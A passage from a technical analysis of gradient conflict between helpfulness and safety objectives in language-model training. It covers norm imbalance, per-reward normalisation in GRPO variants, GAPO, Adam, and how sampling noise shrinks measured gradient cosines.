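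This need not slow safety training down. With plain gradient descent and a fixed step size $\eta$, the safety loss falls by $\eta n_S^2$ at a cosine of zero, exactly as much as if the model trained on safety alone. The cost appears when something limits the length of the whole step. Many training runs clip a long gradient to a maximum length $\ell$. When clipping applies, the safety loss changes by

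$$\Delta L_S \approx -\eta\,\ell\,\frac{n_S\,(n_S + c\,n_H)}{\|g_H+g_S\|}.$$

With $n_S = 1$, $n_H = 10$ and $\ell = 1$, the safety loss falls by $0.10\eta$ at a cosine of zero, a tenth of the drop from safety training alone. At a cosine of 0.5 it falls by $0.57\eta$, because following the helpfulness gradient now also lowers the safety loss.

Fang and colleagues correct for unequal gradient lengths with a step called compatible coordination, whose strength is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the gradients. When the gradients are at right angles, the longer one does not help the shorter one's objective, and the step leaves their sum unchanged.

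### Where the imbalance comes from

The simplest way for one objective to dominate is to have more examples. A batch drawn at random from a mixed dataset weights each objective by its share of the data. Random batches from the second round of HH-RLHF, for example, would give the helpfulness loss 26 times the weight of the harmlessness loss. Averaging each loss over its own batch removes this factor, so a researcher who does this has to multiply each gradient's length by the weight used in training.

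Response length can push either way, depending on whether the loss sums over tokens or averages over them.

The gradient of a preference loss also shrinks as the model learns the preferences. For a pair whose label favours the first response, the weight $\sigma(-m)$ falls from 0.5 at a margin of zero to 0.0067 at a margin of 5. Suppose the helpfulness and safety gradients would be equally long with all margins at zero. If the model has reached a margin of 5 on the safety pairs while the helpfulness margins are still zero, the helpfulness gradient is 75 times as long as the safety gradient. At a cosine of −0.05, the summed step then raises the safety loss, because the harm condition at that cosine is a length ratio above 20.

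That rise limits itself, however, because the safety gradient grows as the safety margin shrinks. If nothing else changes, the ratio falls back to 20 at a margin of about 3.7, where the model still gives the correct label a probability of 97.5%. A nearly saturated safety loss can therefore rise for many steps without changing which response the model ranks higher.

### How GRPO favours the more variable reward

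In reinforcement learning, the scale and spread of the rewards matter most. GRPO with several rewards usually adds them first, then computes each response's advantage from the total. This divides every reward by the same number, the total's standard deviation within the group, so their relative sizes don't change. Here is a made-up group of four responses to one prompt, with population standard deviations (dividing by the number of responses).

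| Response | Helpfulness score | Safety score | Total | Advantage, rewards added first | Advantage, rewards normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 12 | 1.21 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0.73 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 4 | −0.73 | −1 + 1 = 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1.21 | −1 − 1 = −2 |

The helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 4, the safety scores have a standard deviation of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. When GRPO adds the rewards before normalizing them, training makes B more likely and C less likely, although C is safer. Safety still affects the update, because the two safer responses, A and C, have an average advantage of 0.24, while the two less safe ones, B and D, have an average of −0.24.

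As before, assume that the gradient of each response's log-probability is a common part plus a component of its own, and that these components are equally long and at right angles to each other. The helpfulness gradient is then four times as long as the safety gradient. The cosine between them is exactly zero, so the conflict rate would not count this group. Multiplying every safety score by four would make B and C tie, although it would not change how the responses rank on safety.

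Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove a general version of this. For very large groups, the correlation between reward $i$ and the advantage is

$$\frac{\sigma_i^2 + X_i}{\sigma\,\sigma_i},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is that reward's standard deviation, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the total, and $X_i$ is the sum of the reward's covariances with the others. If the rewards are uncorrelated, this is just $\sigma_i/\sigma$. In the example it gives 0.97 for helpfulness and 0.24 for safety.

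Scores can vary because of noise as well as real differences in quality. Ichihara and colleagues illustrate the problem with a choice between 50 options, each with a fixed underlying value. Each of three rewards is that value plus noise, with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1, and the second reward also has a tenth of the first subtracted from it. The same option is best on average for all three rewards, so there is no trade-off between them. GRPO nevertheless failed to learn the two less variable rewards, or learned them slowly.

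When rewards do oppose each other, their negative covariance shrinks the shared denominator and so amplifies noise (*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, 2026). Suppose four responses score 3, 3, 1 and 1 for helpfulness and 1.0, 1.1, 3.0 and 3.1 for safety. The totals are 4.0, 4.1, 4.0 and 4.1, and the advantages are −1, 1, −1 and 1. A difference of 0.1 in the safety score, which may be only noise in the reward model, determines the whole update.

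### Normalising each reward separately

MO-GRPO normalises each reward within the group and then adds the results, as in the last column of the table. With $K$ uncorrelated rewards, each has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the advantage, whatever its scale. In the 50-option problem, this was enough to learn all three rewards.

Ichihara and colleagues also trained language models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Readability scores varied more than accuracy scores. GRPO raised the readability of Llama-3.2-3B's translations from 0.67 to 0.90, but accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60 and the model learned to avoid Japanese characters altogether. GPT-4o-mini rated the trained model's translations above the original model's only 35.6% of the time. With MO-GRPO, readability was 0.69, accuracy was 0.66, and that rate was 68.8%.

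Part of that gap comes from a faulty reward rather than from the imbalance. In translation into Chinese, 68.7% of the GRPO model's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 5.6% for MO-GRPO. After Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for the wrong language, those shares fell to 1.2% for GRPO and 0.6% for MO-GRPO, and the preference rates were 71.5% and 74.0%. Fixing the reward removed most of MO-GRPO's advantage.

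When rewards truly conflict, giving them equal influence can also limit how much the model learns. On general instructions, Ichihara and colleagues combined a reward model that prefers long answers with a reward for staying close to a reference length. With MO-GRPO, Qwen's score from the reward model barely changed (5.55 before training and 5.51 after), and its length score rose only from 0.42 to 0.44. The researchers regard this as the correct outcome. But two gradients of equal magnitude that point in nearly opposite directions almost cancel, so a balanced method may protect both objectives only because the model learns very little. Ichihara and colleagues also warn that equal weights can be wrong for objectives with unequal priority, such as safety and style.

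*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same normalisation to each reward, then rescales the summed advantages across the whole batch so that they do not grow with the number of rewards. Its main argument is that GRPO loses information. With two responses and two yes-or-no rewards, GRPO assigns the same advantages whether the better response wins on one reward or both, while GDPO assigns advantages twice as large when it wins on both.

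One test of this used tool calling, where a correctness reward runs from −3 to 3 and a format reward is 0 or 1. Averaged over five training runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, GDPO raised accuracy from GRPO's 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. A GRPO variant that subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation gave 0% correct formatting. One plausible reason is that ordinary GRPO learns the format from groups whose responses tie on correctness, because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the remaining differences in format reward. Without that division, those groups contribute very little.

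Normalising each reward separately does not make the objectives equally easy to learn. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-1.5B on maths with one reward for a correct answer and one for using at most 4,000 tokens. Both GRPO and GDPO maximised the length reward within about 100 steps, and correctness dropped at first. Accuracy on AIME, a maths competition, was 29.8% before training, 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after GDPO. The model trained with GDPO ended close to its starting accuracy, with far fewer answers over the limit.

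Cutting the weight on the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model's answers exceeded the length limit. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. A developer could apply the same idea to safety by rewarding helpfulness only when a response is safe, instead of searching for the right weight.

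Neither of these papers tests safety, but Fang and colleagues ran both GRPO and GDPO on helpfulness and harmlessness. GDPO averaged 5.174 on helpfulness and 6.435 on harmlessness, and GRPO averaged 5.107 and 6.411. The 0.024 difference in harmlessness is smaller than either method's standard deviation between runs. Simply adding separate gradients, with one shared scale for both rewards, scored higher than GDPO on both objectives. This suggests that scale mismatch was probably not the main obstacle in that experiment, although the methods also differ in how they clip updates.

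### When an objective is already learned

Separate normalisation can magnify meaningless differences in reward, which is a particular problem for safety. On a request for healthy eating tips, all four responses may be perfectly safe, with safety scores of 9.01, 8.99, 9.01 and 8.99. Adding the rewards before normalising keeps these differences negligible next to differences in helpfulness. Normalising the rewards separately turns the safety scores into 1, −1, 1 and −1, so the tiny differences between them count as much as real differences in helpfulness.

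*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general problem with objectives that a model learns at different speeds. In their tool-calling run, the correctness reward levelled off around steps 25 to 30, while the format reward rose mainly afterwards. Their method weights each reward by its coefficient of variation (its standard deviation across the batch divided by its mean), so a reward that has become nearly constant gets a small weight.

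Adding these weights to GDPO raised tool-calling accuracy slightly, from 33.8% to 34.0% in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 35.6% to 36.6% in a 3-billion-parameter one. These are averages over four evaluation runs, which may not capture the variation between training runs. In the larger model, GDPO without the weights did worse than GRPO (36.3%), whereas Liu and colleagues had found the reverse on an earlier version of the benchmark.

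The coefficient of variation also depends on where a reward's scale starts. Adding 10 to every safety score doesn't change how responses compare, but it raises the mean and so lowers the weight on safety. This is awkward for reward models trained on preference pairs, because their loss depends only on differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary.

### GAPO rescales the gradients

Li and colleagues intervene one stage later, on the gradients. They start from the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which chooses non-negative weights that add up to one and make the weighted sum of the gradients as short as possible. Unless the model is already at a Pareto-critical point, a small step along this sum improves every objective.

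MGDA reverses the imbalance of the plain sum. If the helpfulness gradient has length 4, the safety gradient has length 1, and they are at right angles, MGDA gives helpfulness a weight of 1/17 and safety a weight of 16/17. The safety part of the step is then four times as long as the helpfulness part, and both objectives improve by the same amount. This weighting is a poor choice if the safety gradient is short because the model has little left to learn about safety.

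GAPO, short for gradient-adaptive policy optimisation, first replaces each gradient $g_i$ with

$$\frac{g_i}{\|g_i\|^p}$$

and then looks for the shortest weighted sum. If both weights are positive, each objective's improvement is proportional to $\|g_i\|^p$. In the example, $p = 1$ makes the two parts of the step equally long. With $p = 2$ the helpfulness part is four times as long, which is the direction of the plain sum again. Raising $p$ therefore moves the method from favouring the shorter gradient to favouring the longer one.

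Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF and scored it on both datasets with the reward models they had used in training.

| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF: helpful | PKU-SafeRLHF: harmless | HH-RLHF: helpful | HH-RLHF: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.33 | 1.78 | 5.75 | 5.25 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 7.62 | 5.70 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 10.90 | 8.22 |
| GAPO, $p = 1$ | 7.48 | 7.92 | 12.56 | 9.82 |
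| GAPO, $p = 2$ | 7.67 | 6.81 | 12.87 | 9.58 |

Both versions of GAPO beat MGDA on all four scores. The two versions had similar reward-model scores on HH-RLHF, but $p = 1$ did much better than $p = 2$ when GPT-4o compared responses on separate sets of prompts.

It is hard to tell how much of this comes from rescaling. The main text applies the weights to the rescaled gradients, but the update rule in the appendix applies them to the original losses. For two gradients of length 1, the shortest weighted sum gives each a weight of one half. If the code follows the appendix, GAPO with $p = 1$ is ordinary training on the average of the two losses, and its lead over MGDA shows only that MGDA's weights were worse than equal ones. A run with fixed equal weights would test this directly, but the comparison above does not include one. Li and colleagues also compute gradients only in the model's last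 layer to save memory, and the imbalance may differ in other layers.

### Adam and the scale of the losses

Adam's scaling of each parameter's update might seem to solve the problem. Multiplying the whole loss by a constant $a$ multiplies the running average of the gradients, $\hat m$, by $a$, and the running average of their squares, $\hat v$, by $a^2$. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, the update stays the same:

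$$\frac{a\,\hat m}{\sqrt{a^2\,\hat v}} = \frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}} .$$

If a parameter receives gradients from both objectives, however, Adam uses only their sum, so their relative size still affects the update. Suppose a parameter has a steady helpfulness gradient of 4 and a steady safety gradient of −1. The sum is 3, so Adam decreases the parameter. Multiplying both losses by ten doesn't change the update, but multiplying only the safety loss by ten makes the sum −6, so Adam increases the parameter.

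Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning*, derive the same limit for networks with a shared body and a separate output head for each task. Adam cancels the scale of a task's loss only in that task's head, which receives no gradients from other tasks. The scales must also stay constant, because Adam's running averages still contain gradients from before any change. In a two-head reward model, Adam therefore protects only the heads from differences in loss scale. A language model trained with DPO or GRPO usually has no separate heads, so it doesn't get this protection.

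In the shared parameters, Adam can reduce an imbalance or make it worse. Take two pairs of steady gradients, both with a cosine of zero and a norm ratio of 4:

- With $g_H = (4, 0)$ and $g_S = (0, 1)$, the sum is $(4, 1)$. Adam rescales it to $(1, 1)$, so each objective gets an equal step in its own parameter.
- With $g_H = (4, 4)$ and $g_S = (1, -1)$, the sum is $(5, 3)$. Adam again rescales it to $(1, 1)$, which is exactly the helpfulness direction. The safety loss doesn't fall at all, whereas a plain step would have lowered it by $2\eta$.

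Elich and colleagues also studied image models, comparing pairs of gradients from different tasks on the same image with pairs from the same task on different images. The cosines showed no consistent difference, but the lengths were less similar between tasks than between images in every setting they tested. They conclude that unequal gradient lengths, more than opposed directions, distinguish training on several tasks. Their tasks included labelling objects and estimating depth, which use different kinds of losses, so two preference losses of the same form may well produce gradients of more similar length. Giving each task its own Adam averages removed the dependence on scale and beat ordinary Adam with equal weights in almost all their comparisons.

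### Could the published conflicts have raised the safety loss?

*Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* reports cosines of −0.16 and −0.05 between the user-task and safety gradients. To meet the harm condition, the user-task gradient must be more than 6.25 times as long as the safety gradient at −0.16, and more than 20 times as long at −0.05. The saturated preference loss above shows that such ratios are possible, but a cosine alone is not evidence that they occurred.

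With the KL safety loss, the condition is also easy to meet early in training, because the safety gradient starts at zero. A rise in the loss at that point doesn't necessarily mean the model has become less safe.

The condition does not apply to ordinary fine-tuning on maths or code, as in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, because the update contains no safety gradient. A small plain gradient step changes the safety loss by $-\eta\, c\, n_T n_S$, where $n_T$ is the length of the task gradient. Any negative cosine therefore raises the safety loss, and the increase is larger when the gradients are longer. A cosine of −0.05 with long gradients can raise it more than a cosine of −0.16 with short ones.

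Gradient norm ratios are hard to find in work on safety. Elich and colleagues plot magnitude similarity throughout training, but for image models. Ichihara and colleagues plot the standard deviations of their translation rewards, which give a useful indication of the imbalance but don't measure the gradients. Fang and colleagues already compute both gradient lengths at every update. For the version of their method that adds conflicting gradients without projecting them, reporting the ratio at each conflicting update would show how many of these updates raised one of the losses to first order. This would require no extra computation, because calculating the cosine already requires both lengths.

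## How much conflict would sampling noise alone produce?

Sampling noise alone would make about half of all training steps count as gradient conflict if the helpfulness and safety objectives were unrelated. Their true gradients would be at right angles, and noise would push the measured cosine slightly below zero at some steps and slightly above zero at others. Strongly opposed objectives can also produce a conflict rate near 50% if the batches are so small that noise hides the opposition.

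### A true gradient plus an error

A batch gradient is an estimate of the gradient over all the data. Write

$$\hat g_H = G_H + \varepsilon_H, \qquad \hat g_S = G_S + \varepsilon_S ,$$

where $G_H$ and $G_S$ are the true gradients at the current parameters, and the errors depend on which examples fall into each batch. The errors average to zero. If the two batches are independent, noise has no effect on the average inner product:

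$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g_H^\top \hat g_S] = G_H^\top G_S .$$

It does make both gradients longer. With $B$ examples in the helpfulness batch,

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat g_H\|^2 = \|G_H\|^2 + \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_H)}{B},$$

where $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_H)$ is the variance of single-example gradients, summed over all parameters. The cosine divides an unchanged inner product by lengths that are too large, so noise shrinks it towards zero.

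The amount of shrinkage depends on the *gradient noise scale*, which *LIBRA* (2026), following earlier work by McCandlish and colleagues, defines as $N = \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)/\|G\|^2$. When the batch size equals $N$, half of the gradient's squared length is noise. The observed cosine is then approximately

$$c_{\text{obs}} \approx \frac{c_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{(1+N_H/B)(1+N_S/B)}} .$$

### Correcting the cosine

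Two independent batches of helpfulness examples have the same true gradient, so without noise their cosine would be 1. With noise it is about $1/(1+N_H/B)$. This is the same-objective baseline, and it contains exactly the information needed to undo the shrinkage. If $c_{HH'}$ and $c_{SS'}$ are the baselines for helpfulness and safety, the corrected cosine is

$$c_{\text{corr}} = \frac{c_{HS}}{\sqrt{c_{HH'}\,c_{SS'}}} .$$

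Psychologists use the same formula to correct the correlation between two unreliable tests.

Suppose the observed cosine between helpfulness and safety is −0.03, and the baselines are 0.04 and 0.09. The corrected cosine is

$$\frac{-0.03}{\sqrt{0.04 \times 0.09}} = \frac{-0.03}{0.06} = -0.5 .$$

Two objectives can therefore be strongly opposed even when their measured cosine is close to zero. If both baselines were 0.9 instead, the corrected cosine would be −0.033 and the objectives would be almost unrelated.

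The correction is unstable when the baselines are near zero. If the helpfulness baseline of 0.04 could be off by 0.02 either way, the corrected cosine could be anywhere from −0.41 to −0.71. At a baseline of 0.01 it reaches −1, and at smaller positive baselines it falls below −1, which is impossible for a cosine. An estimated baseline can also be negative, in which case the square root may not exist. Researchers can reduce this problem by averaging the inner products over many batches and dividing once at the end.

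The correction could matter for the *SafeGrad* experiment described earlier, in which Yi and colleagues trained with batches of 10 examples. When all the customer's data was harmful, the cosine was only −0.16, which is surprisingly weak for two losses with opposite aims. If the cosine was measured on batches of that size, noise could have weakened it. The same raw value would give a corrected cosine of −0.8 if both baselines were 0.2, which is closer to what such opposed losses should give, but only −0.2 if both were 0.8.

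### How large are the baselines in language models?

The baseline can be estimated from gradient lengths alone, because noise lengthens small-batch gradients more than large-batch ones. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) does this for OLMo language models with one and seven billion parameters. Let $q$ be the squared length of a gradient from a small batch of $b$ examples, and $Q$ the squared length of one from a large batch of $B$ examples. The estimates are

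$$\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma) \approx \frac{bB\,(q-Q)}{B-b}, \qquad \|G\|^2 \approx \frac{BQ-bq}{B-b} .$$

For example, if the squared length averages 100 for single examples and 2.5 for batches of 64, the true squared length is about 0.95 and the noise scale is about 104. The baseline at a batch size of 64 is then 0.38. The paper used these two batch sizes and averaged over 4,096 batches before taking the ratio, which suggests that the individual estimates are quite noisy.

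People usually calculate the noise scale to choose a training batch size. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) warns that the noise scale can underestimate the largest useful batch by orders of magnitude. This doesn't affect its use in correcting a cosine, because the baseline depends only on the variance and the true length.

*Decentralized Instruction Tuning* (2026) comes close to reporting a same-objective baseline. On 100 tasks from Vision-FLAN, a collection of instructions about images, the gradient from 200 examples had an average cosine of 0.847 with a reference gradient from 1,000 examples of the same task. Two independent batches of 200 would agree less, because the reference is less noisy and may include the same 200 examples. If it does, pure noise would give a cosine of $\sqrt{200/1000} \approx 0.45$, and 0.847 implies a noise scale of about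 110. The baseline for two independent batches would then be about 0.65 with 200 examples each and 0.08 with 10 each.

Baselines also differ between tasks, so one objective's baseline cannot be used for the other. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning*, compared the gradients of single examples within each of 30 tasks. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with rank-64 LoRA gradients and took the median cosine over pairs from 32 examples on which the model had low confidence. Tasks with higher medians tended to need fewer training examples, with a rank correlation of 0.675. So disagreement between examples of one task complicates the measurement but also reflects how varied the task is.

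If single-example gradients are equally long and have an average cosine of $\rho$, the baseline for a batch of $B$ is

$$\frac{B\rho}{1+(B-1)\rho} .$$

At a batch size of 32, this gives 0.63 for $\rho = 0.05$ but only 0.14 for $\rho = 0.005$. A safety set made of near-identical refusals probably has a much higher baseline than a varied helpfulness set.

Reinforcement learning may have especially low baselines. In a supplementary analysis, Zhu and colleagues assume that once the common part of the gradients has cancelled, what remains is nearly unrelated even within a task, so two batches of maths problems would also have a cosine near zero. The cross-task cosine of 0.001 that they measured is therefore hard to interpret without the same-task value for comparison.

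### When both objectives share a batch

Everything so far assumes independent batches. Many studies instead compute both gradients on the same examples, so that the errors are no longer independent. Let $h_i$ and $s_i$ be the helpfulness and safety gradients of example $i$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g_H^\top \hat g_S] = \left(1-\frac1B\right) G_H^\top G_S + \frac1B\,\mathbb{E}[h_i^\top s_i] .$$

The last term compares the two objectives on single examples, and it can have the opposite sign from the true inner product.

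In the earlier example about response length, the labels disagreed on only 30% of pairs, yet the true cosine was −1 because every pair had the same margin gradient. If each pair's margin gradient also has a component of its own, ten times as long as the shared part and unrelated to the others, the true cosine is still −1 because these extra components average out over the dataset. But the labels agree on most pairs, and on those pairs the extra components push the two gradients in the same direction. With all margins at zero, the cosine is about +0.36 when both objectives use the same batch of 32 pairs. It becomes negative only once the batch exceeds about 500, and reaches −0.64 at 4,096. With separate batches of 32, it would be about −0.02, which has the right sign but is far too close to zero.

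A positive value from a shared batch correctly describes that batch, because a small step on one loss would lower the other loss on the same 32 pairs. But it doesn't generalise to new pairs.

Fang and colleagues compute the helpfulness and harmlessness gradients on the same responses, so their cosine of 0.66 includes this term. In the made-up batch used earlier to explain that value, where each prompt's gradient is at right angles to the others, the term accounts for the whole cosine. Computing the two gradients on separate halves of the prompts would remove it. The term shrinks as the samples overlap less, which may also help explain why Zhang and Cheng found that cosines followed the correlations between chemical properties only when the properties had enough compounds in common.

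### The chance rate and the spread

If the true gradients are at right angles and the batches are independent, the measured inner product is a sum of many small random terms that average to zero. It is about as likely to be negative as positive, so the conflict rate is close to 50%. Larger batches reduce the errors in the measured gradients but do not lower this rate.

How far the cosine strays from zero depends on how many directions the noise occupies. When noise makes up most of both gradients, the variance of the inner product is $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_H\Sigma_S)/B^2$, and the expected squared lengths are $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_H)/B$ and $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_S)/B$. The batch size cancels, which leaves

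$$\text{standard deviation of } c \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}}, \qquad d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_H)\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_S)}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_H\Sigma_S)} .$$

If the noise is equally strong in $k$ directions and absent from the rest, the effective dimension $d_{\text{eff}}$ is $k$. It equals the parameter count only if the noise is equally strong in every parameter. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the cosine would then have a standard deviation of 0.000016, and almost any measured value would look significant.

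Real gradients are spread much less evenly across directions. One source of variation, such as whether a batch happens to reward long answers, can affect millions of parameters together. If a single direction holds 10% of the noise variance for both objectives, $d_{\text{eff}}$ cannot exceed 100, and the standard deviation of the chance cosine is at least 0.1 however large the model is. Adapters can restrict the directions further. *Beware of the Batch Size* (2026) analyses a simplified LoRA model in which all single-example gradients lie in an $r$-dimensional space, where $r$ is the rank. At rank 8, chance cosines in that model would have a standard deviation of at least 0.35. Actual adapters span many matrices, so their gradients can vary in more directions, but their parameter count is still a poor guide to $d_{\text{eff}}$. Computing the cosine on only selected parameters, as TopK-Cosine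 does, also increases the standard deviation.

### Different readings of the same near-zero cosine

*The Double Dilemma in Multi-Task Radiology Report Generation* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that write chest X-ray reports while also learning clinical tasks such as identifying diseases. In one system, REVTAF, 53.8% of the cosines between the report-writing gradient and the clinical gradient were negative. The paper concludes that this "quantitatively confirms the intrinsic conflict" between the tasks.

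The right comparison is with 50%, not with zero. For $n$ independent steps, the standard error of a 50% rate is $0.5/\sqrt n$. An excess of 3.8 percentage points amounts to two standard errors when

$$n = \left(\frac{2 \times 0.5}{0.038}\right)^2 \approx 700 .$$

Over 100 steps, a rate of 53.8% would be within sampling noise of 50%. If the study counted every update over several passes through its 270,790 training samples, the excess over 50% is probably too large to be chance, although neighbouring steps are not fully independent.

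Even a statistically significant excess over 50% does not show how strong the conflict is. If the cosines follow a normal distribution, a conflict rate of 53.8% puts their mean only a tenth of a standard deviation below zero. Either weak opposition between nearly unrelated tasks or strong opposition under heavy noise could produce that rate. For example, if noise shrinks a true cosine of −0.5 to a measured mean of −0.03, the conflict rate is 84% when the standard deviation is 0.03 but only 54% when it is 0.3. The paper's training procedure also computes all the task gradients from one batch, and the shared examples alone could shift the rate by a few percentage points.

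For a second system, PromptMRG, Zhang and colleagues report a conflict rate of 49.8% and a mean cosine of +0.0027. The rate is almost exactly what chance would produce, and the mean is positive, whereas conflict would make it negative. They nevertheless describe this as the same conflict and conclude that it is universal. The baselines would not be hard to get, since the study already measures the summed noise variance of REVTAF's combined gradient (about 0.32 under ordinary training). Measuring that variance for each task, along with the length of each true gradient, would give both noise scales.

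Other studies interpret similar values differently. Kang (2025), in *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction*, found a mean cosine of −0.0002, with a spread of 0.028, between the gradients for electrical resistivity and hardness, and read the negative sign as a hint of slight conflict. (The abstract instead gives angles of 66 to 75 degrees, which would mean clearly positive cosines.) *TRINITY* (2026), a study of finding highlights in videos, measured cosines that began below zero and settled near zero, and concluded that conflict was negligible. Neither conclusion is safe without a baseline that compares gradients from the same objective.

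In Kang's data, the baseline for hardness may be very low, because only 560 of the 37,818 training samples have a hardness value. A random batch of 32 would include any of them only about 38% of the time, and then usually just one. A gradient from a single sample is mostly noise, so its cosine with any other gradient will be small. The shared part of the network has about 20,000 parameters, which would give a chance spread of 0.007 if they all varied independently. The spread of 0.028 corresponds to roughly 1,300 effective dimensions, if it describes single steps and the true cosine stayed constant.

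A similar mistake occurs when researchers count parameters instead of steps. *Decouple before Integration* (Yuan, Xiao et al., 2026) compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on maths, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B. During joint training, its "conflict ratio" averaged 0.505 and stayed between 0.499 and 0.513 in every ten-step window. The researchers interpret this as persistent conflict. If the ratio were the share of conflicting steps, it would be a multiple of 0.1 in each window, so it is probably the share of parameters on which the two gradients have opposite signs. Unrelated gradients would also have opposite signs on about half of the parameters.

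They also found that the total weight changes from the two kinds of training had opposite signs in 44.91% of parameters, and called this severe interference. This is less disagreement than the 50% expected by chance. If the entries of two vectors follow a joint normal distribution with a common scale, the share of opposite signs is $\arccos(c)/\pi$, where $c$ is the cosine between the vectors, so 44.91% corresponds to a cosine of about +0.16.

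Pruning all but the largest 10% of the supervised changes reduced sign disagreement from 48.33% to 7.1%, measured over the largest 10% of the reinforcement learning changes. Most of this drop is automatic, because an entry set to zero can't have the opposite sign. If the surviving entries were in random places with random signs, the rate would be 5%.

Opposite signs are also common between gradients of the same task. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) trains on several wordings of each task's prompt. The cosines between the gradients for different wordings were consistently positive and fairly high, yet the gradients still had opposite signs on many parameters. The formula predicts this, since a third of the signs are opposite at a cosine of 0.5.

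### Do tasks conflict more than examples of one task?

In 2023, Elich and colleagues compared gradients between image tasks and between images of one task, and found a consistent difference only in gradient length. The results for direction were mixed. For street scenes, the variation in the cosine between tasks fell entirely within the variation between images of one task. For 40 attributes of faces, the opposite was mostly true. The share of parameters with opposite signs was similar between tasks and between images, for both street scenes and faces.

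As Elich and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison isn't direct. The between-task cosine compares gradients from the same image, so it includes a shared-example term that the between-image cosine lacks. Single-image gradients are also extremely noisy, which pulls both cosines towards zero and hides differences between them. A fairer comparison would use different images in both cases and change only whether the task is the same. For language models, the work by Je and Raffel and the study of prompt wordings cover the within-task half of this comparison. Neither includes helpfulness and safety gradients from the same model, which this question requires.

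### Low conflict in pretraining

*PiKE*, the pretraining study by Li, Deng and colleagues, found very little conflict. Gradient cosines between languages seldom fell below −0.1 and were higher for related languages such as English and German. Cosines between six kinds of English text, including books, news and forums, were mostly positive. Sampling noise on independent batches cannot produce a consistently positive cosine, so this is good evidence that the gradients from these kinds of text are aligned.

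*PiKE*'s measured cosines are weaker evidence about how strong any conflict was. With baselines of 0.1, an observed cosine of −0.1 would mean that the true gradients are completely opposed. *PiKE*'s theory states its limit on conflict in terms of true gradients, but the paper uses the measured cosines to argue that this limit is small. Those cosines understate the conflict unless they were measured on batches large enough to make noise negligible.

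Sampling noise may also explain the fall in the cosines during training. According to *LIBRA*, the noise scale generally grows as the loss falls, so at a fixed batch size the baselines should fall too. Suppose two domains have a true cosine of 0.8 throughout. With batches of 256, a noise scale that grows from 64 to 2,304 would lower both baselines from 0.8 to 0.1 and the observed cosine from 0.64 to 0.08. The domains may have grown less alike as the model moved from basic grammar to more specialised knowledge, but the raw curves are not enough to distinguish this from growing noise.

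To decide how much data to draw from each domain, *PiKE* already estimates the squared length and variance of each domain's gradient every 1,000 steps. Those two estimates and the batch size are enough to calculate the baseline conflict expected from sampling noise alone.

Li, Deng and colleagues also found that PCGrad did about as well as ordinary mixing in a 270-million-parameter multilingual model, which they attribute to conflict being rare. Frequent but weak conflict could produce the same result, because at a cosine of −0.05 the component that projection removes from each gradient is only a twentieth as long as the gradient itself.

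### Tests for sampling noise

**Larger batches.** If noise is hiding real opposition, the observed cosine should move away from zero as the batch grows, at a rate that the baselines predict. In the worked case, with a true cosine of −0.5 and baselines of 0.04 and 0.09 at a batch size of 64, the values would be:

| Batch size | Helpfulness baseline | Safety baseline | Observed cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
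| 64 | 0.04 | 0.09 | −0.03 |
| 256 | 0.14 | 0.28 | −0.10 |
| 1,024 | 0.40 | 0.61 | −0.25 |
| 4,096 | 0.73 | 0.86 | −0.40 |

If the true gradients are at right angles, the average stays at zero and the conflict rate stays near 50%. Larger batches do not remove the effect of label errors, because a wrong label in the dataset contributes to the true gradient.

**Repeated batches at fixed parameters.** Measuring once per training step mixes sampling noise with real changes in the model. A researcher can instead load a saved model and draw, say, 20 independent batches for each objective without updating anything. This doesn't require storing 40 gradients. Let $T_H$ and $T_S$ be the running sums of the $k$ gradients for each objective. Then

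$$\widehat{G_H^\top G_S} = \frac{T_H^\top T_S}{k^2}, \qquad \widehat{\|G_H\|^2} = \frac{\|T_H\|^2-\sum_i \|\hat g_{H,i}\|^2}{k(k-1)},$$

and likewise for safety. Subtracting the individual squared lengths removes each batch's product with itself, which is where the noise would otherwise inflate the result. The corrected cosine is the estimated inner product divided by the square root of the two estimated squared lengths. Repeating the procedure with fresh batches shows how far the answer varies. Memory can be reduced further by keeping only some of the entries: *Decentralized Instruction Tuning* kept one gradient entry in five, and its cosines correlated above 0.98 with those from full gradients.

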